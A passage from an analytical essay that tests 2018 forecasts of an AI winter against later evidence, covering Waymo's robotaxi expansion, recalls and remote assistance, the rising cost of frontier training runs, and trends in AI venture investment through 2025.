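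"Winter" is a reasonable word for what happened in this one sector, because companies closed and car makers withdrew their money. Falling share prices alone would have amounted to a hype correction, especially in a year when technology shares fell generally. However, Alphabet, which owns Waymo, and Amazon, which owns its smaller rival Zoox, kept funding those companies. Investors were also still funding other kinds of AI, and in the same newsletter Oreskovic reported that two companies making text and image generators had just raised more than $100 million each. He also expected those who believed in self-driving cars to be proved right after "quite awhile".

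Unlike most of the other companies that failed, Cruise already had driverless taxis on the streets. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise was slow to tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permits. General Motors halted the service and, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024.

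### Waymo's growth

In 2021 Piekniewski wrote that Waymo was not ready to expand beyond a few suburbs, because its cars depended on detailed maps, good weather, clean sensors and a lot of maintenance. This was a fair description of the service at the time. Waymo had let the public ride without a safety driver since October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and raised $16 billion in February 2026 to expand further. It started 2026 in five cities. It reached 14 in September, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November it was operating in 15 metropolitan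 areas.

Growth since the spring is harder to measure. On 17 November Waymo still claimed only "over half a million trips each week". The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates that the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, based on the size of the fleet and the distance it covers. Driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million a week, but the cars drove many of those miles without a rider. In California, where Waymo has to report its operations, its cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1%.

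Hubbard's monthly figures are more encouraging. After a weak July and August, Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September, 50% more than a year before. But that was only about 8% above April's weekly peak, and Waymo (2025) had expected to be giving a million rides a week nationally by the end of 2026, a target it will almost certainly miss. A service giving half a million rides a week is very late by the promises of 2016, but far larger than anything Piekniewski thought possible in 2021.

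Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These are the company's own comparisons, and the results depend heavily on which human drivers and roads are used. The reports to California's regulator are also favorable. Waymo had 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. This rate cannot be compared with statistics for human drivers, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers rarely report minor collisions.

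Driving enough miles to make a meaningful comparison of deaths is also easier than it was in 2018. Waymo was covering about 50 million driverless miles a quarter by October 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive the 270 million miles needed.

### Failures that crash statistics miss

Many of Waymo's worst episodes involved no collision. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as if it had stop signs on every side, as human drivers do, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended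 the service. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the fleet was small. After the power cut, it promised an update that would let the cars make more of these decisions without confirmation.

Freeways have caused more lasting trouble. On 19 May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after several had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. The federal recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*,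 the department called Waymo's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo stopped freeway rides in every state, although the ban covered only California. The ban came six months after the first pause, despite the corrective measures that followed, so Waymo had not solved a problem it had known about since at least May. Later in November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because of a fault involving closed freeway lanes and a second fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the second as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

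The cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still do things that almost no human driver would. If a car enters a construction zone and leaves without hitting anyone, the crash statistics don't include it, even if workers had to jump out of the way. The endless edge cases that the insider described in 2018 have become rarer, but a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week will encounter some of them every day.

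### The people behind the cars

Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups of people who keep Waymo's service running. Customer agents talk to passengers. When a car has trouble, remote staff look through its cameras and give it an instruction, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. The car works out how to follow the instruction, and the staff do not steer or brake. Gig workers who find jobs through an app called Honk earn around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

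In November 2025, a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot load outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way each time, worried that it had not detected the truck's driver. After a long pause, the car turned partway round, stopped, and then drove off uphill. Brooks inferred that it had finally called for help and that someone had pointed it in a new direction.

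How often the cars need help matters for Brooks's claim that they are not really driverless, and for the business. At the start of 2026 he wrote that robotaxi companies do not advertise the rate, but that people believed it was once every few miles. California's data suggest a much lower rate. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or about four per 100 rides and one per 200 miles. The count may leave out requests that cars send while still moving, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

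At the reported rate, removing the driver saves a great deal of labour. Waymo's cars in California made about 1,760 such stops a day while giving about 44,000 rides. If each stop took an employee five minutes, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts. Human drivers giving 20 rides a shift would need more than 2,000 shifts to provide the same number of rides. But the power cut showed that many cars can need help at once, which this calculation ignores. A company can either pay extra staff to be on standby or accept that the service will occasionally stop.

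The forecasters of 2018 were right that there could be no profit without removing the driver, but it is still uncertain whether Waymo's driverless service can be profitable. Besides remote staff, the company has to pay for cleaning, charging and towing, and its cars drive nearly as many miles empty as with passengers. Brooks put its annual revenue at about $350 million at the end of 2025, which is small compared with the $16 billion it raised soon afterwards.

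### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. By October the company had reported at least seven accidents. That month Musk announced that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, to about 60. He had also promised service in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Tesla was operating in none of them by then. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a human in a front seat or in a car following it. He is a harsh critic of Tesla, but by his 2019 test the number of its taxis remained at or near zero.

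Waymo's success vindicates self-driving cars more than it vindicates the purest form of deep learning, which Nvidia was promoting in 2018, because Waymo uses lidar and detailed maps alongside its neural networks. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and learning, and Musk has called lidar a crutch. Piekniewski took a middle position in 2021. He wrote that lidar cannot be strictly necessary, since people drive with only their eyes, but that Teslas would be much safer with it because software was still bad at working out the shape of a scene from pictures.

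At the start of 2026, Zoox was running small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco with vehicles that have no steering wheel, and was not yet charging for rides. The Chinese search company Baidu was much further along. At the end of October 2025 it reported 250,000 driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had given that April. Two independent companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were also running driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, so the technology did not depend on one American company with a rich owner.

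### Scoring Brooks's predictions

Brooks's dated predictions of January 2018 also covered driverless taxis. The table gives the main ones in shortened wording, with the position in late 2026:

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 | Right, unless suburbs count |
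| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo reached 10 cities in 2026, with cars used only as taxis | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city, even in a restricted area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Wrong on a plain reading |
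| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has plans to do so | First date right, second in doubt |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | No earlier than 2035 | No such service | Open |

In mid-2026 Brooks said the 50-city prediction was safe, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and did not think it could then grow fivefold in 2027. But with 15 areas, Waymo would need to grow only a little more than threefold, roughly what it managed in 2026, and some of those areas contain more than one of the 100 biggest cities. He is still likely to be right, given the freeway ban and the recalls, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

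Brooks's prediction about arbitrary pick-up points is the hardest to defend. Such a service arrived more than seven years before the earliest date he had allowed. He acknowledged in 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he put it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but are not what people had promised. He argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input after the passenger named a destination. Waymo's cars rely on human help, so in his view the companies have still not delivered the technology his prediction was about.

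This defence is partly convincing. The power cut showed that the service can stop when the remote staff cannot keep up, and a car that depends on them is less autonomous than the one the companies advertised in 2017.

But it changes the test after the event, because the 2018 entry does not mention remote staff. Brooks wrote beside the entry, "This is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today". That describes what a passenger can do, and a passenger in San Francisco can now do most of it. Waymo also meets all three criteria of the test he set for Tesla in 2019, which he wrote then that anyone claiming to have autonomous taxis must meet. In mid-2026 he also agreed to count services with remote operators towards his 50-city prediction, because the world had "changed out from under" him. If such services also count for the 2032 prediction, that prediction is wrong.

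Brooks can better defend his prediction with another of his complaints, that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. If "arbitrary" means any spot where a human driver would stop, the service does not quite qualify. But the prediction would then be only narrowly correct, even though it put such a service at least 14 years away.

### What became of the premise

The third premise of the winter argument, that self-driving cars would not arrive as promised, was correct. Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed their dates by years, and Ford and General Motors eventually abandoned driverless taxis. Brooks and Piekniewski deserve credit for voicing their doubts while large companies were still setting deadlines.

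Piekniewski also expected the development of self-driving cars to end abruptly, which did not happen. The sector in the United States shrank to a few companies with wealthy backers, one of which built a service that runs in limited areas, relies on remote help and does not yet use freeways. In late 2022, an observer could reasonably have thought his prediction was about to come true.

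## Whether larger experiments had become unaffordable

In July 2019 Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told a conference that the field's growing need for computing power was "keeping me up at night". According to VentureBeat, he thought companies like Facebook and Google were already close to the most they could afford to spend on one experiment. Unlike Piekniewski, he said larger experiments still brought gains, but he added that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year.

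More money can restore progress only if scale helps. If scale helps but is too expensive, progress depends on prices, budgets and what the results are worth, all of which can change.

### "Nobody can afford that"

In December 2019, Pesenti told Will Knight of Wired that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might now be "in seven figures". He said it would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that", so the field would hit a wall at some point, and in many ways already had. Some areas still had room to scale, he said, but in most areas researchers would have to weigh costs against benefits and get more out of the compute they had.

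In the same interview he said that scaling offered an advantage and that the field was "still progressing pretty fast". The number of developers at Facebook using AI was more than doubling every year. He predicted no collapse in funding. The news site Mic nevertheless reported the interview under the headline *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* and suggested that AI might be reaching its ceiling.

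If the cost of an experiment grew tenfold each year from $1 million in 2019, it would reach $100 million in 2021, $1 billion in 2022 and $10 trillion in 2026. The last figure is about half the size of the American economy in 2018. The growth had to slow, and Pesenti expected it to slow before an experiment cost $100 million. That was a low limit even then, since Microsoft had agreed earlier in 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

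### Carey's ceilings

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had already worked out how long the money could last, in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. If *d* is the number of years the price takes to fall tenfold, the cost of the largest experiment grows each year by

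1/0.97 − 1/*d* powers of ten.

This gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 to 1.3 years. Carey's range of 1.1 to 1.4 years is slightly too high because of an arithmetic slip, but the difference hardly matters.

The starting point was AlphaGo Zero, which Carey estimated had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. This figure was uncertain because the final training run alone would have cost $35 million at the prices Google charged the public for its chips, but perhaps only $3 million at Google's internal cost.

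Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, so Carey took $20 billion as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. If the trend continued, experiments would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years, or around 2022. A government willing to spend 1% of American output, as the United States had on the Manhattan Project, could spend up to $200 billion and sustain the trend for five or six years. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and might well stop sooner.

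Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction, because private companies would have run out of money by then.

Carey's ceiling on private spending was at least 200 times Pesenti's. Carey estimated what the richest companies could pay, while Pesenti, who had a budget to manage, was presumably thinking of what a company would consider worth paying.

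### The price of a smaller error

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, July 2020) made the most detailed case for such a limit. It examined 1,058 papers to see how much compute each improvement had taken.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020) first derived a theoretical minimum for how fast compute must grow as performance improves. Deep learning works well when a network has more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the data. Training compute depends on the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, and therefore grows with the square of the data. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error then takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute, so compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance.

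In practice it grew faster. For ImageNet, the team found

compute ∝ (1 / error)⁹,

with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would take 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. This is an average over many designs, and good ones did much better: ResNet had halved AlexNet's error with about twenty times the compute.

The team then projected that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and raise the cost of training from around $1 million to around $100 billion. This multiple fits an exponent of about 14, which the team had estimated separately using data on the hardware used in training. With an exponent of nine, the multiple would be about 1,800 and the cost roughly $2 billion. Companies now spend far more than $2 billion on AI, so whether the target was affordable depended on the exponent, which the data could not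 determine very precisely.

Thompson and colleagues used the projections to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and did not expect anybody to pay such sums. They warned that performance would stagnate without those gains. They did not predict a winter, and they credited the rapid growth in computing power with ending the last one.

Their exponents were not too pessimistic in general. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models, compute grows with the twentieth power of performance, far faster than the ninth. Companies paid for the compute anyway because a small fall in a language model's error brought abilities that customers wanted, whereas slightly better photo labelling would not have justified spending $100 billion.

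### What the largest runs have cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 models that had been among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. A company can use its chips again after a training run, so the researchers counted only the value that the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that this value falls continuously at about 32% a year:

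hardware cost ≈ value at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32.

Hardware worth $100 million would therefore lose about $8 million of its value in a three-month run. By this method, training OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, cost $40 million, more than training any other publicly announced model up to then. The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

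The research institute Epoch AI, where several of these researchers worked, later estimated the cost of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI put it at $490 million. The table compares the two estimates with what steady growth from $1 million in 2019 would have produced:

| Year | At tenfold growth a year | At 2.4-fold growth a year | Estimated cost of a leading model |
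|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 million | $1 million | Seven figures, according to Pesenti |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $33 million | $40 million (GPT-4) |
| 2025 | $1 trillion | $190 million | $490 million (Grok 4) |

Pesenti was right that tenfold growth could not last, but his claim that nobody would pay nine figures for an experiment was proved wrong in less than six years. It was proved wrong even sooner if "cost" means the purchase price of the hardware, which Cottier and colleagues estimated at $800 million for GPT-4's training.

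His claim about ten figures is harder to settle. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's database, which was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or how long they train them, so a company may have spent a billion dollars on a run without outsiders knowing. Companies could certainly afford to. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

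Growth in compute slowed as well. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 3,100 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used eight years earlier, or a little under threefold growth a year. If the old trend had continued for Brockman's five more years, compute would have grown more than 100,000-fold by 2023.

However, AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, and growth looks much faster among language models alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts that growth at fivefold a year since 2020, which is half the rate in OpenAI's chart but still compounds to a factor of about 10,000.

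### Why companies could pay

Most of the growth in training compute has come from spending more money rather than from cheaper computation. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would give a tenfold improvement in about six years. This is well within the range that Carey assumed in 2018, and the thousandfold gain from specialised hardware did not arrive. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which, multiplied by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar, gives the fivefold annual growth in compute.

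Companies have also trained for longer, which lets them build a larger model with the same chips. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The lengthening cannot continue much longer, because a run of more than about nine months is probably not worthwhile, and runs for leading models may reach that length around 2027.

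Better algorithms let researchers achieve more with the same compute. Thompson and colleagues had estimated from the ImageNet papers that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in compute, though they doubted that this held for the very best systems. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

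Finding those improvements is itself expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went into the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Companies worked hard on efficiency, as Pesenti had recommended, but they used the gains to build better models, and their total spending kept rising.

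Revenue paid for part of this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, and a run as expensive as Grok 4 would cost little more than 1% of that. Pesenti had seen something similar at Facebook, where the systems that choose advertisements and posts earned several times his department's budget. In 2019 nobody knew whether large language models would ever earn this kind of money. If they had not, investors might have refused to pay for nine-figure runs, and Pesenti's ceiling might have held for much longer.

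### Pesenti's later view

Pesenti had left the company, by then called Meta, when he discussed large language models in a December 2022 interview, Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*. He said scale was "working amazingly well" and that he was "blown away" by what the models could do. A year earlier, he said, he would not have guessed that they would get so far. He thought Gary Marcus overdid his criticism, because the progress was undeniable.

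He still worried about cost. Shortly before he left, Meta had switched on one of the world's largest computing clusters for AI, which he called "staggeringly expensive", though he would not reveal the price. In 2019 he had thought nobody could afford the next experiments, and now he feared that only a few companies could. He did not see how to avoid this "given how well it works", although he still thought the field was wasteful and could become more efficient. He was encouraged that Stable Diffusion, a free image generator he could run on his own computer, had followed so soon after OpenAI's DALL-E.

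This fear proved better founded than his forecast of 2019. Universities have reached the cost limit that Pesenti described. Of the notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies produced 87 and universities produced one.

He also remained doubtful about the models themselves. They were hard to control, made things up and reproduced crude stereotypes, for instance in generated pictures of chief executives. He described programs that write code as a very smart auto-complete that would not put developers out of work, and he thought the field was "1% done" on the way to human intelligence.

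### The limit in 2026

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and cannot grow indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that the leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips only by taking a growing share of it. Once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as it does. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now rising about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the training compute of the largest language models.

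Training costs could also reach Carey's ceilings within a few years. If they kept rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run would pass $20 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. Lack of money had not stopped the growth by late 2026. An August 2026 study in Epoch AI's collection *The finances of AI* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But a June study in the same collection found that the largest cloud companies would soon be investing more than their businesses brought in, which leaves them increasingly dependent on lenders and investors.

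## Whether disappointed investors would leave

Piekniewski thought investors would leave AI the way they leave a crashing stock market. In a crash, he wrote on 6 June 2018, people sell in "sudden, violent attacks of panic" rather than slowly admitting that they overpaid, and some of them talk up their holdings at the same time to attract buyers.

### How expectations could drain the money

In his account, returns first fall short of what investors expected, then seed financing dries up, and the winter becomes official once nobody is left to buy existing stakes.

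The usual way of valuing an uncertain profit shows why expectations can matter more than present revenue. If a company has a probability *p* of being worth *X* in *T* years, and investors want a return of *r* a year, the most they should pay for it today is

value = *pX* / (1 + *r*)^*T*.

Suppose a self-driving start-up has an even chance of being worth $10 billion in three years, and investors want a return of 30% a year. The company is worth about $2.3 billion now. If its launch slips by six years, its present value falls 79%, to about $470 million, even though its chance of success and its value if it succeeds have not changed. Today's revenue matters only as evidence about that chance and that eventual value.

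But the formula values one company at a time. Delays to self-driving cars lower the value of the companies developing them, and would lower the value of a translation company only if investors took the delays as evidence about deep learning as a whole. Piekniewski assumed that investors would, because he thought self-driving cars were the focus of the whole boom and saw little else to excite anyone. He listed some working applications, such as image search and speech recognition, but reckoned they were almost three years old.

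### The halving rule

Piekniewski also estimated how quickly panic would drive investors away. He supposed that each self-driving death or failed start-up would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. The share left after *n* such events would then be (1/2)^*n*, or about 3% after five.

The rule does not say whether a death counts when the car was only assisting a human driver, so company failures are easier to count. Between June 2019 and October 2022, Drive.ai, Uber's self-driving unit, Voyage, Lyft's unit and Argo AI all closed or changed hands. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, recorded 6,283 venture deals in AI in 2018 and 7,238 in 2023 (Burke, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report*). Five halvings would have cut the 2018 figure to about 196 a year. Two of the five were parts of larger companies rather than start-ups, but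 even three halvings would have left fewer than 800 deals.

These figures count deals rather than investors, and one investor can make many deals. Even so, the steepest fall, from 9,645 deals in 2021 to 7,238 in 2023, was only 25%, while a single halving would have been 50%. A much smaller loss per failure also fits badly. If each failure had driven away just 10% of investors, five failures would have left 59% of them, yet there were 15% more deals in 2023 than in 2018. Something else could have been drawing investors in faster than the failures drove them out. Language models later drew investors in, but most of the growth came before ChatGPT.

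### Why the totals for 2018 disagree

Anyone who wanted to know in 2019 how much money was at stake could find wildly different answers. Chapman (2019), in *VCs Plowed a Record $9.3 Billion Into AI Startups Last Year*, reported a figure from the accountants PwC and the data company CB Insights. PitchBook's figure for the same year was nearly $40 billion. Later sources give still larger ones:

| Source | Investment in 2018 | What it covers |
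|---|---|---|
| PwC and CB Insights | $9.3 billion | Venture capital for American AI companies |
| PitchBook, as of 2019 | Nearly $40 billion | Venture capital worldwide |
| Stanford HAI, private investment | $43.1 billion | Venture capital and other private funding worldwide |
| PitchBook, as of 2024 | $61.9 billion | Venture capital worldwide |
| Stanford HAI, all corporate investment | $79.6 billion | Private funding plus mergers, minority stakes and share offerings |

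Geography explains only part of the gap. In *Tracking AI Investment*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, American companies account for 64% of the disclosed money in 2019, so leaving out the rest of the world should reduce a total by about 36%, not by three quarters.

A looser definition of an AI company can add a lot to estimates of AI investment. Burke's list of large AI deals includes Ramp, which issues company credit cards, and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Many investors also never disclose what they paid. CSET found nearly $40 billion in disclosed deals for 2019, including mergers, and estimated that the true market could be twice as large.

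Databases also add past data later, which can change the totals for earlier years. PitchBook's figure for 2018 rose by more than half in about four years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that its data supplier, Quid, keeps adding companies, which sometimes raises the totals for past years. Press reports also disagreed about how much investment had grown. Chapman called the $9.3 billion a 72% rise on 2017, while BigDATAwire's *VC Funding for AI Slows, But Don’t Expect Another AI Winter* (2019) put the rise at nearly 10%. The 2019 AI Index put private investment in 2019 above $70 billion, according to Tech Brew (2019), whereas the 2026 edition puts it at $58.2 billion.

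A rise or fall is therefore meaningful only within one series. Comparing PwC's $9.3 billion for 2018 with a worldwide figure for a later year would make investment appear to have grown far more than it did.

### Investment from 2015 to 2025

The series in the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's index is the longest of these. It counts AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million. The last column, from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) up to 2024 and Stanford HAI for 2025, counts companies that received funding for the first time:

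| Year | Private investment ($ billion) | All corporate investment ($ billion) | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Not given | 25.4 | 572 |
| 2016 | Not given | 33.8 | 712 |
| 2017 | 25.7 | 53.7 | 983 |
| 2018 | 43.1 | 79.6 | 1,234 |
| 2019 | 58.2 | 103.3 | 1,198 |
| 2020 | 73.8 | 221.9 | 1,406 |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 | 1,876 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 | 1,601 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 | 1,891 |
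| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 | 2,049 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 | 3,499 |

Private investment is a better test of Piekniewski's forecast than the wider total, which a few large transactions can change sharply. In 2020 the wider total more than doubled, largely through purchases of minority stakes, while private investment rose by 27%. Private investment in 2025 was eight times its 2018 level. Inflation explains very little of that increase, since American consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter in the same period.

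The table also excludes public money and companies' internal spending on research or data centres, according to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026). Some of the biggest spenders on AI, including Alphabet and Microsoft, therefore appear only when they invest in other companies.

The annual figures also don't show that Piekniewski's forecast briefly looked plausible. By PwC's count, venture funding for AI fell from $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2018 to $2.6 billion in the fourth and $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2019. A single $940 million investment in the driverless delivery company Nuro made up almost half of that last quarter's total, as BigDATAwire noted when it told readers not to expect a winter yet. The investment was in self-driving vehicles, the application that was expected to scare investors away, and without it funding would have fallen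 by about 60% in six months.

China came closer to the predicted exodus. By CSET's estimate, investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then lost most of that gain by 2019. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape* links the fall to wider trends in China's technology sector. Investment elsewhere kept growing.

### The fall after 2021

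A larger fall came three years later. Private investment dropped by 22% in 2022 and by another 8% in 2023, and the wider total fell by 44% over the two years. The number and value of large rounds fell much further. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023) lists 53 rounds of $100 million or more in the first quarter of 2021, worth $13.9 billion, and eight in the first quarter of 2023, worth $2.0 billion.

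That last figure is too small to include the roughly $10 billion that newspapers said Microsoft was investing in OpenAI in January 2023. CB Insights measured ordinary venture investors pulling back just as a different kind of investor, such as Microsoft, was arriving.

The fall in funding was a hype correction, much of it from the exceptional year of 2021, and it was too short and shallow to be an AI winter. It lasted two years, and at its lowest, funding was still 79% above its 2019 level. Interest held up better than funding, since 18% more companies received their first investment in 2023 than in 2022. AI was also not the main cause of the fall. Venture capital shrank in most sectors as interest rates rose, because a higher *r* in the valuation formula reduces the value of distant profits in any sector.

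The money also did not leave in the order Piekniewski had described. If seed financing dries up first, the number of newly funded companies should fall before total investment does. Both fell in 2022, and the number of newly funded companies recovered a year before the total. Annual figures could hide a lead of a few months, and a company's first recorded funding is not always seed money, but there is no sign here of a long shortage of seed money while later-stage investment stayed strong.

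The sceptics have a better case if generative AI, meaning systems that produce text and images, is excluded. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index implies that investors put about $4 billion into generative AI in 2022 and about $28.6 billion in 2023. The rest of the field received about $76 billion in 2023, a little over half the 2021 peak for all AI, and about $117 billion in 2024, still below that peak. The boom that Piekniewski was writing about did deflate, but investment in generative AI hid much of the decline.

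Subtracting generative AI investment from the total probably exaggerates how far funding would have fallen, because some of those investors would otherwise have backed something else in AI. Even after the subtraction, investment in 2023 was slightly higher than in 2020, which nobody at the time called a winter year. But if language models had arrived three years later, the years after 2021 might have looked much more like the predicted winter.

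### From cars to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after Argo AI closed. By the end of 2023, according to Burke, OpenAI had raised $10.3 billion in venture capital and Anthropic, then less than three years old, had raised $7.3 billion. Waymo had raised $5.5 billion.

The gap then widened. In 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, self-driving vehicles received $7.9 billion, or 2.3% of private investment in AI, while companies that build AI models or the infrastructure for them received $143.2 billion, or 42%. The second category is broader than language models, since it also includes research and governance, but it was by far the largest. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, about twice the self-driving total for all of 2025 but less than half of the $40 billion that OpenAI had raised in March 2025.

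Investors evidently did not treat delays in self-driving cars as evidence against language models, and they had some reason not to. A chatbot that makes mistakes can be worth $20 a month to someone who checks its answers, unlike a self-driving taxi that still needs a driver. Errors have such different consequences in the two products that the failure of one is weak evidence about the market for the other, even though both rely on deep learning. For disappointment to spread as Piekniewski predicted, investors would have had to care more about the shared method than about the customers.

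Revenue arrived quickly enough to keep investors interested. Stanford HAI's chart of annualized revenue shows OpenAI at $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion by early 2026. Piekniewski reasonably argued that revenue alone could not prevent a winter, but these figures also raised people's estimates of future profit, which he argued was what mattered.

### Who was paying

In the earlier AI winters, a few officials could do great harm to the field. Britain's Science Research Council and the Pentagon's research agency sold no AI products, so officials who had lost patience with a programme could end it and save money without losing any income.

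Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, already had profits from advertising, software and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), and AI could improve all three businesses. They also did not need to sell their AI research to a later investor, so the step in which "the market truly runs out of buyers" did not apply to them.

Alphabet's DeepMind was an early test of whether disappointed investors would leave. Marcus (2019) warned in *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that continued losses could endanger investment in AI. DeepMind had lost $572 million in 2018 and more than $1 billion over three years, and it owed more than $1 billion within twelve months. A start-up in that position would have needed new investors at once, but Alphabet made a profit of about $30 billion in 2018, and DeepMind's loss was roughly 2% of that. Marcus did not think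 the losses meant that AI was collapsing, because research costs money.

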